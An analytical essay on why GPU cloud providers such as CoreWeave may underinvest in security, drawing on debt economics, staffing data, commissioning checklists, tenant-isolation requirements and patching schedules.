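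Shorter loans would also help, because debt that falls due before a security decision cannot distort it. But GPU loans run for years, and a launch team makes many of its security decisions in the first few weeks. Borrowers could also renegotiate, and CoreWeave's lenders have already changed terms when the alternative was worse for them.

### When lenders bear the loss

Debt overhang leads owners to neglect useful investments, and debt can also encourage them to gamble. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, pointed out that nobody will lend $100 million to a business in which the owner has invested $10,000, because the owner would choose projects with enormous payoffs and very little chance of success. The owner would keep most of the gain if a project worked, and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Economists call this risk-shifting.

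The cause is limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. In the last row of the table, the owners' stake is worth $20 million, so if a breach costs the provider $50 million, the owners lose $20 million and the lenders lose the other $30 million. The owners consider only their own loss, so they spend $1 million on security.

Suppose a provider owes $1 billion and is deciding whether to finish its security tests before opening a cluster. If it finishes them, it will be worth $1.05 billion. If it skips them, it earns an extra $20 million but runs a 10% risk of a breach costing $500 million.

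| | With tests | Without tests, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1,050 million | $1,020 million |
| What lenders get | $1,000 million | $957 million |
| What owners get | $50 million | $63 million |

Skipping the tests destroys $30 million of value on average but leaves the owners $13 million better off. The owners would prefer to do the tests if the company were worth more than $1.18 billion with the tests done, because they would then have enough of their own money at risk. So the temptation to skip them depends less on how much a provider owes than on how little would be left for its owners after it paid its debts.

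If lenders expect this, they charge more at the start. In Jensen and Meckling's example, an owner promises a safe project, sells bonds and then switches to a risky one. Bondholders who expect the switch pay less for the bonds, so the owner bears the cost. A neocloud could lower its interest rate by convincing lenders that it would not take risks with security, but only if they could verify this.

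Small providers can have the same incentive to underspend on security without any debt. The owners of a debt-free neocloud worth $20 million can lose only $20 million in a breach, and in the example they would also spend $1 million. The rest of the damage would fall on tenants and suppliers instead of lenders. Poor security at a small provider may therefore result from its size, even when debt appears to be the cause.

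### Launch dates are easy to measure

In the analysis so far, the owners make every decision, but in practice engineers and their managers decide what to work on each day. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that they had not modeled conflicts between senior managers and the chief information security officer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this concern can justify a fixed salary, even when the employer can measure one task well and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

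In the main version of their model, an employee finds effort equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. Under that assumption, an engineer who earned a bonus for launches and nothing for security would spend every hour on launches, however small the bonus. Real engineers have professional pride, so the effect should be weaker but in the same direction.

A neocloud's launch date is easy to measure. The customer either accepts the cluster or does not, and under some loans an officer has reported progress to lenders every month. A flaw in tenant isolation is harder to notice because the cluster works just as well until somebody exploits it. Debt can worsen this imbalance by adding lenders to the people who ask about the launch date. The owners might want to spend $9 million on security and still get less protection than they paid for.

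Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A neocloud could have security engineers who earn nothing extra for on-time launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom also argue that restrictions can replace rewards, so a provider might forbid launches without a security engineer's approval. This rule would work only if managers supported an engineer who withheld approval while a customer was waiting.

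### When buyers cannot tell the difference

Anderson applied another economic idea, George Akerlof's "market for lemons", to security. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which are which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

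Something similar could happen with GPU clusters. If tenants cannot tell whether a provider has isolated them properly, they won't pay extra for isolation, and a provider that spends more on it must charge the same as one that doesn't. Independent evaluations should help, but Anderson warned that a vendor who pays for an evaluation will look for the least demanding evaluator.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objected to the comparison, arguing that sellers of security know as little as buyers. It cited a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. Some neoclouds probably fit this description better than Akerlof's, since companies new to the business may not know that their clusters are insecure. Telling these companies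 might do more good than changing their incentives.

Neither version fits the leading AI labs very well. Their security chiefs take part in contract negotiations, and a large customer can insist on testing a cluster, but a startup that rents eight GPUs for a weekend has to trust the provider.

### Selling first and fixing later

The Gordon-Loeb model cannot explain why a provider would postpone security work, because the company in it makes only one investment decision. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original model as a static framework in which the size of the threat, the vulnerability and the loss stay constant. Explaining security debt requires a model in which the company can also invest later.

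*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) explains why software companies have an incentive to release buggier products early. The version published in 2006 traces this incentive to the fixed cost of writing a patch, which is roughly the same whether a thousand people install it or a million. A company can therefore wait until it has more customers and then repair all their copies together.

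This is not always bad for customers, who get to use the product sooner. In the model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one whose product is more valuable to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it also spends more on patches. Arora and colleagues would therefore not count every known flaw at launch as a failure, provided the company later fixes it. Anderson also called it rational in many markets to ship first and get the product right by the third version, because the first company to win customers can often keep them.

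The argument applies only partly to neoclouds. If a script costs $500,000 to write and then fixes every server automatically, the cost per server falls from $500 to $100 as the provider grows from 1,000 servers to 5,000, so waiting makes sense on cost alone. But if each server needs $200 of staff time and downtime, the total rises from $200,000 to $1 million over the same period. By then the servers may also have tenants, and the provider would have to arrange the downtime with them. A provider following this logic would postpone fixes that can be automated and finish server-by-server work before launch.

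### Whether money is really short

Security costs little compared with GPUs. CoreWeave plans capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion for 2026, or about $100 million a day, so the $9 million in the example would cover roughly two hours of it. Hiring 500 more security staff at a hypothetical $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, about half a percent of the planned spending. A company that can raise the money for its planned spending could presumably raise the extra $200 million too.

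The comparison is a little too generous, though, because a loan secured on GPUs pays for equipment, not salaries. Gordon and Loeb noticed that companies treat much of their security budget as running costs even when it behaves like a long-term investment. The 500 staff would cost $50 million a quarter, and CoreWeave's operating income already falls far short of its interest. But the annual cost of $200 million is only about 1.5% of the revenue analysts expected for the year. Lack of cash could well limit security at a provider close to default, but it is a weak explanation for low security spending at a company still raising billions.

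Time is a more convincing limit on security spending. Suppose each dollar of security work before launch also costs the provider a dollar in delay. The total to minimize becomes 2z + S × L. If L is $50 million, the best spending falls from $2.16 million to $1.24 million, a larger drop than the one caused by a 30% chance of losing the firm to lenders. If each dollar of work instead causes nine dollars of delay, the best spending is zero.

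A ratio like that is plausible. If a $1 billion loan accrues about $1.5 million of interest a week, a one-week test that took $150,000 of staff time would cost ten times as much in interest. This applies only to work that delays the launch. A provider can write an incident plan or train its staff during construction.

Engineers' time is also scarce. The people who can check the isolation on a new network are often the same people who can get the network running, and a provider can't get more of them in the final week by spending more.

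### Contracts a provider hopes to win

Owners also have a strong reason to avoid breaches if they expect to stay in business. Suppose a breach would drive away tenants and cost the provider in the example $100 million of future profit. Its L rises from $50 million to $150 million, and its best security spending rises to about $4.5 million. With a 30% chance that lenders take over first, it would still spend $3.6 million, more than the debt-free provider with no reputation to lose.

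Fast growth strengthens this incentive, since a growing neocloud constantly needs new customers and investors. Shorter contracts, like those behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, should do the same, because tenants decide sooner whether to renew. Reputation matters less if tenants never learn of a breach, or if moving their data elsewhere would cost them more than staying. It also matters less to owners who doubt that the company will survive until the next renewal, and heavy debt could weaken the incentive most by raising that doubt.

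### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Tenants bear most of the harm | Debt-free providers and hyperscalers also underspend, and providers that accept more liability spend more |
| Debt overhang | Spending falls as default becomes more likely, especially where owners must put in new money, and recovers after they pay down debt |
| Risk-shifting | Providers with little equity run the risk of rare, ruinous breaches but still guard against small, frequent losses |
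| Launches crowd out security | Security is worse where the same engineers handle both, and better where someone independent can stop a launch |
| Hidden quality | Providers spend on what buyers can see, such as certificates, and do better for tenants who run their own tests |
| Selling first, fixing later | Providers launch with flaws that one software update can fix, and fix them soon afterward |
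| Delay is expensive | Providers skip steps that hold up a launch but keep up with security work that doesn't |
| Reputation | Providers with many renewals ahead of them spend more, even if they have a lot of debt |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some are hard to tell apart from outside. Debt overhang and the cost of delay are the easiest to distinguish. An owner who expects lenders to take the benefit has less reason to pay for any security, including staff training that doesn't delay a launch. If the problem is delay, the provider would keep training staff as normal but drop the last checks before handover. A provider's records of what it cut, and when, would therefore be more useful evidence than the size of its security budget.

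## Whether security staff keep pace with new data centers

A provider that opened data centers much faster than it hired people would probably fall behind on security work, whatever its budget. CoreWeave publishes enough to check whether its total staff kept pace with its data centers. The *Prospectus* for its March 2025 initial public offering gives its headcount at the end of 2024, and its annual report gives the headcount at the end of 2025.

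| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 881 | 2,189 | +148% |
| Data centers | 32 | 43 | +34% |
| Active power | About 360 MW | Over 850 MW | +136% |
| Employees per data center | 27.5 | 50.9 | +85% |
| Employees per megawatt | 2.4 | 2.6 | +5% |

Total staffing kept pace with new data centers in 2025. It also kept pace with the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million, which rose by about 150%.

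The rise in employees per data center overstates the improvement in staffing, because the data centers also got bigger. Their average active power was 7 megawatts at the end of 2023, 11 a year later and 20 at the end of 2025. Power is a better guide than the number of data centers to how many servers the staff look after, and employees per megawatt rose only slightly. There would be no increase if "over 850" megawatts meant 895.

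Keeping pace may have been harder in 2024 than in 2025. CoreWeave's power grew fivefold in 2024, from about 70 megawatts, and its sites increased from 10 to 32. Its staff grew more slowly than its power unless it started the year with fewer than about 170 employees.

Growth has not slowed since. CoreWeave had 51 data centers and 1.5 gigawatts of power at the end of June 2026, according to Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). To keep 2.6 employees per megawatt, it would have had to add nearly 1,700 people in six months, compared with the 1,308 it added in all of 2025. Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that third-quarter revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier. CoreWeave aims to have more than 8 gigawatts by 2030, which would take over 20,000 employees at the same ratio, so it presumably expects each employee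 to look after more servers by then.

### Whom the headcount includes

Some of the new employees came from companies that CoreWeave bought in 2025. To match its growth in power, CoreWeave needed about 2,080 employees at the end of the year, and it had 109 more than that. If the four acquisitions together brought in more than 109 people, which seems quite possible, staffing in the original business fell slightly behind the growth in power.

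Other new hires work in sales. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter, shows sales and marketing costs rising from $11 million to $69 million in a year, while revenue roughly doubled. Costs are only a rough guide to headcount, but the sales force probably grew faster than the company as a whole.

The headcount, however, leaves out people who work for CoreWeave's landlords. CoreWeave leases its existing data center space and does not control how the owners run the buildings, so the guards and maintenance crews there may not be CoreWeave employees. CoreWeave reviews the owners' security measures but warns investors that it cannot be sure they are sufficient.

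More of this work will move to CoreWeave as it develops its own data centers, starting with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. CoreWeave acknowledges that it has limited experience developing data centers. A provider in that position could raise its ratio of staff to megawatts by hiring dozens of guards and building managers, without adding anyone who could check network isolation.

### Security work that grows with the business

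Doubling the number of servers does not double the work for every security task, because some tasks depend on how many buildings or customers a provider has, and others on how many kinds of equipment it uses.

| Work | What makes it grow | What software can do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | Sites | Check badges and record video | Escort visitors and respond to alarms |
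| Access reviews, which check that people still need the permissions they have | Employees and systems | List permissions and remove those of people who have left | Decide who still needs what |
| Patching | Types of hardware and software | Install a tested update on thousands of servers | Test it on each type and agree on downtime with tenants |
| Managing encryption keys | Customers and services | Create and replace keys on a schedule | Deal with exceptions and exposed keys |
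| Monitoring | Servers and customers | Discard most of the alerts | Investigate the rest |

Patching benefits most from scale, because once engineers have tested an update on one type of server, installing it on 50,000 takes little more of their time than installing it on 5,000. But CoreWeave plans to run four generations of Nvidia GPUs at once, from Ampere to the new Rubin, and it connects them with two kinds of network, which could mean eight combinations to test. CoreWeave also takes pride in being among the first to install each new generation, when engineers everywhere have had the least time to find its flaws.

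The work of reviewing employees' access can grow faster than headcount. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 881 employees has access to 20 systems, and that a reviewer needs one minute to check each employee's permissions on each system. One full review would take about 290 hours. With 2,189 employees and 25 systems each, it would take about 910 hours, which is three times as much work for two and a half times as many employees. Software could approve routine cases once someone had decided which cases are routine.

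Some security work hardly grows as a provider adds data centers. Staffing a monitoring desk around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes at least five people once holidays are included. Five people are 5% of the staff at a neocloud with 100 employees and about 0.2% at CoreWeave. Small providers are therefore more likely to go without night cover, even if they grow slowly and have no debt.

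### The time it takes to add people

Suppose a provider hires security engineers in proportion to its power, but each one takes four months to recruit and another four to learn the systems. Its trained team is then the right size for the company of eight months ago. At CoreWeave's 2025 growth rate, the company was only 56% of its current size eight months earlier, compared with 94% for a company growing by 10% a year. Fast growth can leave a team badly short even if nobody cuts its budget or tells it to skip anything.

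The remedy is to hire security staff early, and a neocloud with signed contracts can predict its growth. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts of power, more than three times its active power. But hiring eight months ahead means paying salaries before the new capacity earns anything, and GPU loans do not cover salaries. Heavy debt could worsen the shortage by discouraging a provider from hiring early.

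Debt may also affect recruitment through the share price. CoreWeave pays its staff partly in shares, which cost it $153 million in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $70,000 for each person employed at the start of the quarter. Executives probably received far more than the average engineer. By November 10, the shares had fallen more than 40% that autumn. An experienced security engineer with an offer from a hyperscaler might now ask CoreWeave for more cash, or turn it down.

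New staff also lack knowledge of the company. At least 1,308 of CoreWeave's 2,189 employees, or about 60%, had joined within the year, and the share must be higher because some of the original 881 will have left. Even an engineer with 20 years' experience has to learn which of the provider's servers are set up differently and why. Only longer-serving staff can teach this, and the launch teams need them too.

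CoreWeave has started an early-career apprenticeship program. This should ease the labor shortage in the long run, but in the first months an apprentice takes up more of an experienced colleague's time than an experienced hire does.

### Systems that come with acquisitions

CoreWeave bought four companies in 2025. The first, Weights & Biases, makes software that AI developers use to record and compare their experiments. CoreWeave then bought OpenPipe, which trains AI agents, in September; Marimo, which makes a programming tool, in October; and Monolith, which makes engineering software for industry, in November.

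Each acquired company had its own code, user accounts and suppliers, and presumably its own security debt. The buyer has to find out what it has acquired, decide which systems to keep, and match their access rules to its own. Until then, its security team looks after several companies' systems at once. The acquired products may also hold sensitive material, since records of experiments can reveal how a customer trained its model.

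The work is harder when the buyer connects the systems quickly. CoreWeave launched a joint product from Weights & Biases and OpenPipe in October, about a month after buying OpenPipe. CoreWeave also lets customers compare events on their servers with the performance of their models, which requires some link between the two sets of systems. A weakness in the acquired software could then affect a customer who had worried only about the GPUs.

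CoreWeave may have done much of the checking before it completed the purchases, and the acquired engineers already knew their own products. Any security staff at the acquired companies would have joined CoreWeave too. The burden depends on how many of those people stayed, which CoreWeave's total headcount does not show. Acquiring companies is also a separate decision from building data centers, so any security debt that acquisitions bring does not come from delivery dates in GPU loans.

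### How many people work on security

According to a passage from CoreWeave's annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), the company has dedicated staff for a dozen security functions. These include security engineering, fixing vulnerabilities, monitoring for insiders who misuse their access, and "offensive security", which means attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The passage does not include a headcount, and its description would fit a team with two people per function or twenty.

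A count of security staff would still need a benchmark. Companies often judge security spending as a share of the technology budget, or security staff as a share of all employees. For a neocloud, these two measures give very different answers. If CoreWeave spent 1% of its planned 2026 capital spending on security staff at $400,000 each, it would employ about 900. If security staff made up 5% of its 2025 workforce, it would have 109 of them. Both percentages are invented, but a critic could use the first measure to call a team of 300 far too small, and CoreWeave could use the second to call it generous.

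The disagreement arises because neoclouds own a lot of equipment and employ few people. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about $14 million of property and equipment per employee. A benchmark based on banks or retailers would compare CoreWeave with companies that have far more employees per dollar of computing equipment. Hyperscalers would be a better comparison if they could count the staff who protect their clouds separately from those who protect their other products.

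The number of overdue repairs per engineer, and whether it is rising, would be more useful for judging security debt than even a good staffing ratio, which would not show how well the team is doing. A team of 50 with a shrinking backlog is keeping up better than a team of 300 with a growing one.

### Weaknesses in CoreWeave's financial controls

There is firmer evidence that one part of CoreWeave did not keep pace. The company has reported material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial-reporting controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go unnoticed. It lists three:

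- It lacked effective general controls over the computer applications behind its financial reports.
- It did not sufficiently separate duties, so one person could have too much control over a transaction.
- It had too few qualified people in accounting, finance and operations.

CoreWeave attributes the weaknesses to its rapid growth and to having been a private company, without the staff and systems that public companies need for their accounts. It does not mention debt as a cause. The weaknesses did not lead to a material misstatement, and newly listed companies often report similar problems.

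CoreWeave has been slow to fix the three weaknesses. Garfinkle (2025) reported in March that the company expected repairs to continue until 2026, although it had hired a finance chief from Google Cloud the year before. CoreWeave also brought in consultants, recruited more accountants and introduced controls over who can use its systems and who can change its programs. All three weaknesses were still open on March 31, 2026. Part of the delay is unavoidable because new controls have to work for some time before managers can test them and declare the problem solved.

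The weaknesses concern accounting systems, so they don't prove that cybersecurity is poor. A provider can keep careless books and still protect its tenants' data well. CoreWeave also had reason to prioritize security, because it had AI labs as customers before outsiders expected it to meet public-company accounting standards.

But the failures involved deciding who can log in to a system and preventing one person from both making and approving a change, which are basic to security as well as accounting. CoreWeave attributes them to growth that outran its people and processes. It had identified the problem, hired experts and faced close attention from investors, but a year later it had not finished fixing it. If security work on its clusters had fallen behind in the same way, catching up would probably take a year or more, and the company might double in size again in that time.

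CoreWeave also warns in its quarterly report that growth "places a significant strain" on its managers and engineers. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so this one adds little to the evidence from the accounts.

### The provider's case

CoreWeave can reply that headcount is the wrong measure because it designed its cloud to need few people. Its Mission Control software sets up and tests servers automatically, records who did what and sends the records to customers' own security systems. CoreWeave can apply the same settings everywhere, whereas a traditional company might have an engineer configure each machine. This should prevent some of the forgotten exceptions that build up when people are in a hurry. But a mistake in the standard settings reaches every server, so a provider that relies on automation needs a few very good people to check it.

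CoreWeave also hires people who are already trained. It uses outside penetration testers, who attack its systems with permission, and keeps forensic investigators on call. Its chief information security officer has held the same job at other companies. Outside help suits work that comes in bursts, such as testing a new design. It is less useful for daily work like access reviews, where the reviewer has to know what each employee does. A tester's report also adds to the backlog until staff fix the problems it lists.

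CoreWeave says that no cybersecurity incident has materially affected its business so far. This is only weak evidence in its favor, because a breach that was disastrous for one small tenant might not be material to a company that large, and an intruder who copied a model and left might go unnoticed.

CoreWeave's board oversight of security looks thin for a company growing this fast. The chief information security officer briefs the directors once a year, with further updates as needed. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, CoreWeave more than doubled its power and its staff and bought four companies. A director who relied on the annual briefing could therefore have been using information from when the company was less than half its current size.

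## Which security steps a rushed cluster launch can skip, and what fixing them later costs

Commissioning is the configuration and testing that turns installed hardware into a cluster ready for customers. Rushed staff can skip parts of it. Customers notice some omissions within hours but may never notice others.

Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* covers how to deploy racks of its GB200 and GB300 GPUs. Staff count the parts, set up a management server and define the networks. They then prepare operating-system images, power on the racks, update the firmware and install the software that schedules jobs. They finish with tests and signatures. Other providers work in a different order, but most clusters need some version of the steps below. Nvidia's separate requirements for companies that want to rent GPUs to it describe much of the security these steps should provide (Nvidia,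 2026).

| Step | What a secure setup requires | What the customer notices if staff skip the security work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and firmware | A record of every part, and signed firmware in a known good version | Usually nothing |
| Management network | A separate network for the servers' controllers, with one guarded way in and no default passwords | Nothing |
| Operating-system images | Current software, with unneeded services turned off and no leftover keys | Nothing |
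| Network partitions and keys | A separate partition for each tenant, and secret keys that protect the network's settings | Usually nothing |
| Storage permissions | Encrypted disks, and volumes that only their owner can open | Nothing, because the customer's own files open normally |
| Monitoring | Logs of who did what, and dashboards that can read only one tenant's data | Perhaps another tenant's machines on the dashboard |
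| Burn-in tests | Removal of test accounts and data after the heavy load | Nothing |
| Acceptance | Proof that attempts to reach other tenants fail | Nothing |

Firmware, the low-level software inside each component, is slow to update. On a GB200 tray, staff update the controller, cut the power, update the main boards and cut the power again. Each of the nine switches in a rack needs three restarts. These updates don't disrupt customers if staff do them before anyone is using the rack.

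Nvidia also requires providers to erase the drives, clear the GPUs' memory and restore firmware to a known good state between tenants. The servers' controllers must be out of reach of tenants and the public internet, and staff may log in to them only through a single well-protected machine.

Some equipment arrives with settings that suit a single owner better than a cloud. For example, the data processing units that help keep tenants apart trust the server's administrator by default. Nanos and colleagues point out that in a bare-metal cloud the administrator is often the tenant, whom the provider wants to keep out. The provider therefore has to switch each unit to a stricter mode.

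InfiniBand, a fast network that links GPUs in many clusters, needs similar attention. Its keys control access but do not encrypt data, according to Nvidia. A partition key determines which machines can communicate. Nvidia's management software starts every machine as a full member of one default partition, so they can all reach each other. Nvidia therefore tells providers to restrict membership of the default partition, create a partition for each tenant and turn on a separate key for each type of management command, preferably before starting the program that runs the network. The GPUs can still exchange data at full speed without any of these steps, which may be why one provider could leave out a key in a rushed handover.

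### Tests of speed and tests of separation

Published acceptance criteria contain many more performance tests than isolation tests. A performance test checks that customers can do something they are allowed to do, whereas testing isolation requires staff to try something forbidden and check that it fails.

AMD considers a cluster of MI355X GPUs ready for use only if each server detects all eight of its GPUs and moves data between them at 304 gigabytes per second or more. The cluster must also train a large language model for 24 hours without failing. AMD says that passing these tests confirms that the cluster is properly configured, but none of them involves a second tenant. A longer AMD guide includes a network test that requires every node and link to be accessible, which a cluster would pass even if its machines could also reach every other customer's machines.

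Nvidia's deployment checklist has roughly 400 items, nine of them under the security heading. Some network items are very exact, such as setting the gateway metric to 5 on one network, but firewall rules need only be "configured appropriately". The commands for a quick final check cover addresses, power, firmware and health, but none tests whether one tenant can reach another. However, the checklist also serves companies that build clusters for themselves and have no tenants to separate, and it does list enforced security policies among the conditions for success.

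Nvidia is stricter when it is the customer. It requires that no tenant be able to reach or observe another. Its performance requirement is easier to verify than this isolation requirement. Each block of the cluster, for example 512 GPUs, must perform within 5% of a target Nvidia sets. Nvidia is building automated tests for as many of the other requirements as it can. Where no clear test exists, as with many operating practices, providers grade themselves and Nvidia reviews the results.

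Customers' priorities explain some of this imbalance. In *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* (Yeruva, 2026), AMD presents software that tests nodes automatically before they enter production, because one weak connection can slow an entire training job. A customer who pays by the hour will complain about the slowdown the same day.

Outside evaluators also used to focus less on security than on other matters. For *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), SemiAnalysis sent providers a list of criteria with four questions on security and dozens on storage, networking, reliability and other matters. Some providers then hurried to patch critical flaws they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. Others first installed Slurm, a standard program for scheduling jobs, about a week before handing over a test cluster. These providers were certainly rushing, but the flaws had gone unpatched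 because the providers didn't know about them. In 2026 SemiAnalysis added full security audits.

Security checks need not take long. The minimum run times for AMD's tests add up to about 51 hours if staff run them one after another. By contrast, Nanos and colleagues say their automated audit takes a few minutes, although it covers only a small part of what they examine. A provider could also set up two accounts and try to reach one account's machines, storage and dashboards from the other. A script could run this test before every handover.

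A deadline is therefore a poor reason to skip the audit for missing controls, though it is a better reason to leave them unfixed. A provider that finds a missing partition on the last day has to change the network and repeat some of the 51 hours of tests. Staff who expect this may prefer to run the audit after the launch.

### The cost of taking nodes out of service

Once customers are using a cluster, staff usually have to drain a node before they can work on it. They stop new jobs from starting there and wait for the current ones to finish or save their progress. The provider can estimate the cost as follows:

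lost revenue = GPUs × hours out of service × hourly price

If 10,000 GPUs are each out of service for six hours at $2.50 an hour, the provider loses $150,000.

CoreWeave's figures allow a rough check on that price. Dividing the nearly $13 billion of revenue expected for 2026 by a year's use of its 1.5 gigawatts gives about $1 per kilowatt-hour. A GPU in a current Nvidia rack, with its share of the other equipment, uses about 1.8 kilowatts. At that rate it would earn about $1.80 an hour, and the same work would cost about $108,000. The average covers old and new contracts and some capacity that was not yet bringing in revenue, so a newly rented cluster may well earn more.

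Neither sum is large for a cluster of this size. At $2.50 an hour each, 10,000 GPUs earn about $219 million a year. Taking them all offline for six hours of work every month would cost $1.8 million a year, or 0.8% of that revenue.

The formula also shows that postponing the work does not always cost extra rent. If the work would have delayed the launch by six hours, the provider loses the same $150,000 whether it does the work before or after the launch. Doing it early saves rent only if the cluster is waiting for something else anyway, such as a late cable delivery. After the launch, however, staff also have to agree on a time with the tenant, drain the nodes and retest them, and the tenant may lose work.

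Spare nodes can reduce the lost revenue. A provider with 200 spare GPUs could update the cluster in 50 batches of 200, moving the tenant's work to the spares each time. If each move takes 15 minutes, the amount lost depends on what the tenant is running.

| Method | Time to finish | GPU-hours the tenant loses | Value at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the whole cluster | 6 hours | 60,000 | $150,000 |
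| Use spares while the tenant runs many separate jobs | 12.5 days | 2,500 | $6,250 |
| Use spares while the tenant runs one job on every GPU | 12.5 days | 125,000 | $312,500 |

In the last row, each of the 50 moves interrupts all 10,000 GPUs. A tenant training one very large model should therefore prefer a single shutdown, while a tenant answering questions from the public should prefer batches.

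Using 200 spare GPUs for 12.5 days takes 60,000 GPU-hours, exactly as many as the shutdown. Using spares is better for the provider only because it already keeps them for broken machines, but it has fewer available for breakdowns until the update is finished.

### Who pays for the downtime

Under CoreWeave's bare-metal contract with OpenAI, OpenAI owes no fees for services it does not receive during planned outages. CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of ordinary maintenance and 24 hours' notice of critical maintenance. Its contract with Meta is more favorable to CoreWeave, which can suspend service for emergency maintenance or to protect its systems, at its own discretion and without liability. A patch that takes a cluster offline for six hours could therefore cost CoreWeave six hours' rent under the OpenAI contract and perhaps nothing under the Meta contract.

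Smaller providers' terms also affect when they patch. Atlas Cloud's *Service Level Agreement* credits 60 hours to a customer who cannot use five GPUs for 12 hours, but it does not count planned downtime announced at least 48 hours ahead. Under such a rule, a provider might save money by waiting two days to patch a flaw that attackers are already using. GMI Cloud also excludes announced scheduled maintenance. It excludes downtime caused by a security breach only if it has made reasonable efforts to keep its systems up to date, which gives it a reason to patch.

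Tenants can also delay patches. As a customer, Nvidia expects to be able to postpone ordinary maintenance for at least two weeks and accepts the risk of using the machines in the meantime. A provider can therefore have a patch ready but still run the old version because its customer is in the middle of a training run. In an emergency, the provider may give only minutes' notice.

### Quick patches and redesigns

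Some fixes need only a software update or a changed setting. One provider that Nanos and colleagues tested closed a serious leak between tenants within a week. A redesign takes longer because the tenants have to move.

A common shortcut is to have tenants share a Kubernetes control plane, the set of programs that decides which machine runs which job. Nvidia requires a separate one for each tenant. A provider that launched with a shared control plane has to build the new ones and then move each tenant's jobs and storage connections across. It also has to replace any passwords and access keys that other tenants could have read.

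Nvidia expects a provider to be able to set up each new control plane in under 30 minutes. Moving the tenants takes most of the time, and that work grows with the number of tenants. In a hypothetical case where moving one tenant takes five days of staff time, a provider with 40 tenants would need 200 days, and one that waited until it had 100 would need 500. A provider that used separate control planes from the start would not have to move any tenants.

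In tests by Nanos and colleagues, one provider took a few months to fix its shared control plane, and the testers had to follow up several times. The fix was mainly to upgrade an open-source program and follow its instructions, so the provider's slow response may have mattered as much as the design.

A simple setting can become harder to fix once a tenant has used the machine. Before handover, staff only need to switch the data processing unit to its stricter mode. Afterward, they should also reinstall the unit's software, because a tenant with full administrator rights could have altered it, and wiping the server would not undo the change.

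A provider that has to launch with a security step missing can at least record it. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to document every exception to the rules on fixing vulnerabilities and get Nvidia's approval for it. Accepted risks must also have an expiry date. These requirements would keep a postponed fix from being forgotten when the launch team moves to the next site.

A provider could also stop opening clusters until it caught up on security work, much as Zoom froze new features for 90 days in 2020. Doing so would delay the income from those clusters, and the provider might then fail the financial tests in its loan agreements.

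### How long flaws stay open

Most of the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested patch on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, and only a few automatically monitor new security bulletins. On a monthly cycle, a flaw disclosed on a random day stays unpatched for about 15 days on average. If the tenant then defers the patch for two weeks, the average rises to 29 days.

Some flaws stay open much longer. In the 2026 tests, several providers were still vulnerable to a weakness in Nvidia's container software that researchers had described publicly in 2025. Veracode found many flaws still open after a year at organizations in general, so neoclouds are not unusual in this. A provider that actually patched every month would be doing much better than that.

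Attackers can work faster than either schedule. With help from AI models, Nanos and colleagues built a working attack on a badly outdated cluster in an afternoon. They also warn that freely available models make it easy to turn a published description of a flaw into an attack. They found no surge in reported flaws in Nvidia's GPU driver or in widely used programs such as Kubernetes and Docker, though they had expected AI to cause one. Providers may therefore have much less time to install about as many patches as before.

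Nvidia's requirements leave patch deadlines to each contract. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management* (2026), from an earlier edition, covered isolation, encryption and wiping machines between tenants. Nvidia added the operating rules, including those on patching, in September 2026, so contracts signed before then may not include them.

Patching faster can also cause outages. In *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), SemiAnalysis blames hurried upgrades for recent outages, including one at the US Federal Aviation Administration that stopped flights from taking off. It expects more outages if researchers announce a way to break RSA, which much of the world's software uses for digital signatures, because everyone would have to replace it at once. At the end of November 2026, such a break was still a rumor.

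Nvidia requires providers to install new firmware in stages and to stop if a stage fails. This protects most of the cluster from a bad update but leaves the last servers unpatched for longer. A provider with good automatic tests can shorten the stages, so the tests that help it launch quickly should also help it patch quickly.

### Why a new site may be more secure

A provider opening a new site has no outdated software to support, no forgotten scripts and no tenants whose jobs it might interrupt, so it can install the latest version of everything on the first day. An older company may have to keep an insecure system running because customers depend on it.

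Automation can also spread good settings quickly. AMD advises providers to set up and test one server completely, then copy its configuration to the rest. Nvidia's checklist similarly has staff prepare one "golden" tray and clone it. If the first server's settings are secure, the copies will be too, even if the launch team is tired. Copying also spreads mistakes, but the same mistake on a thousand servers is easier to find and correct than a different one on each.

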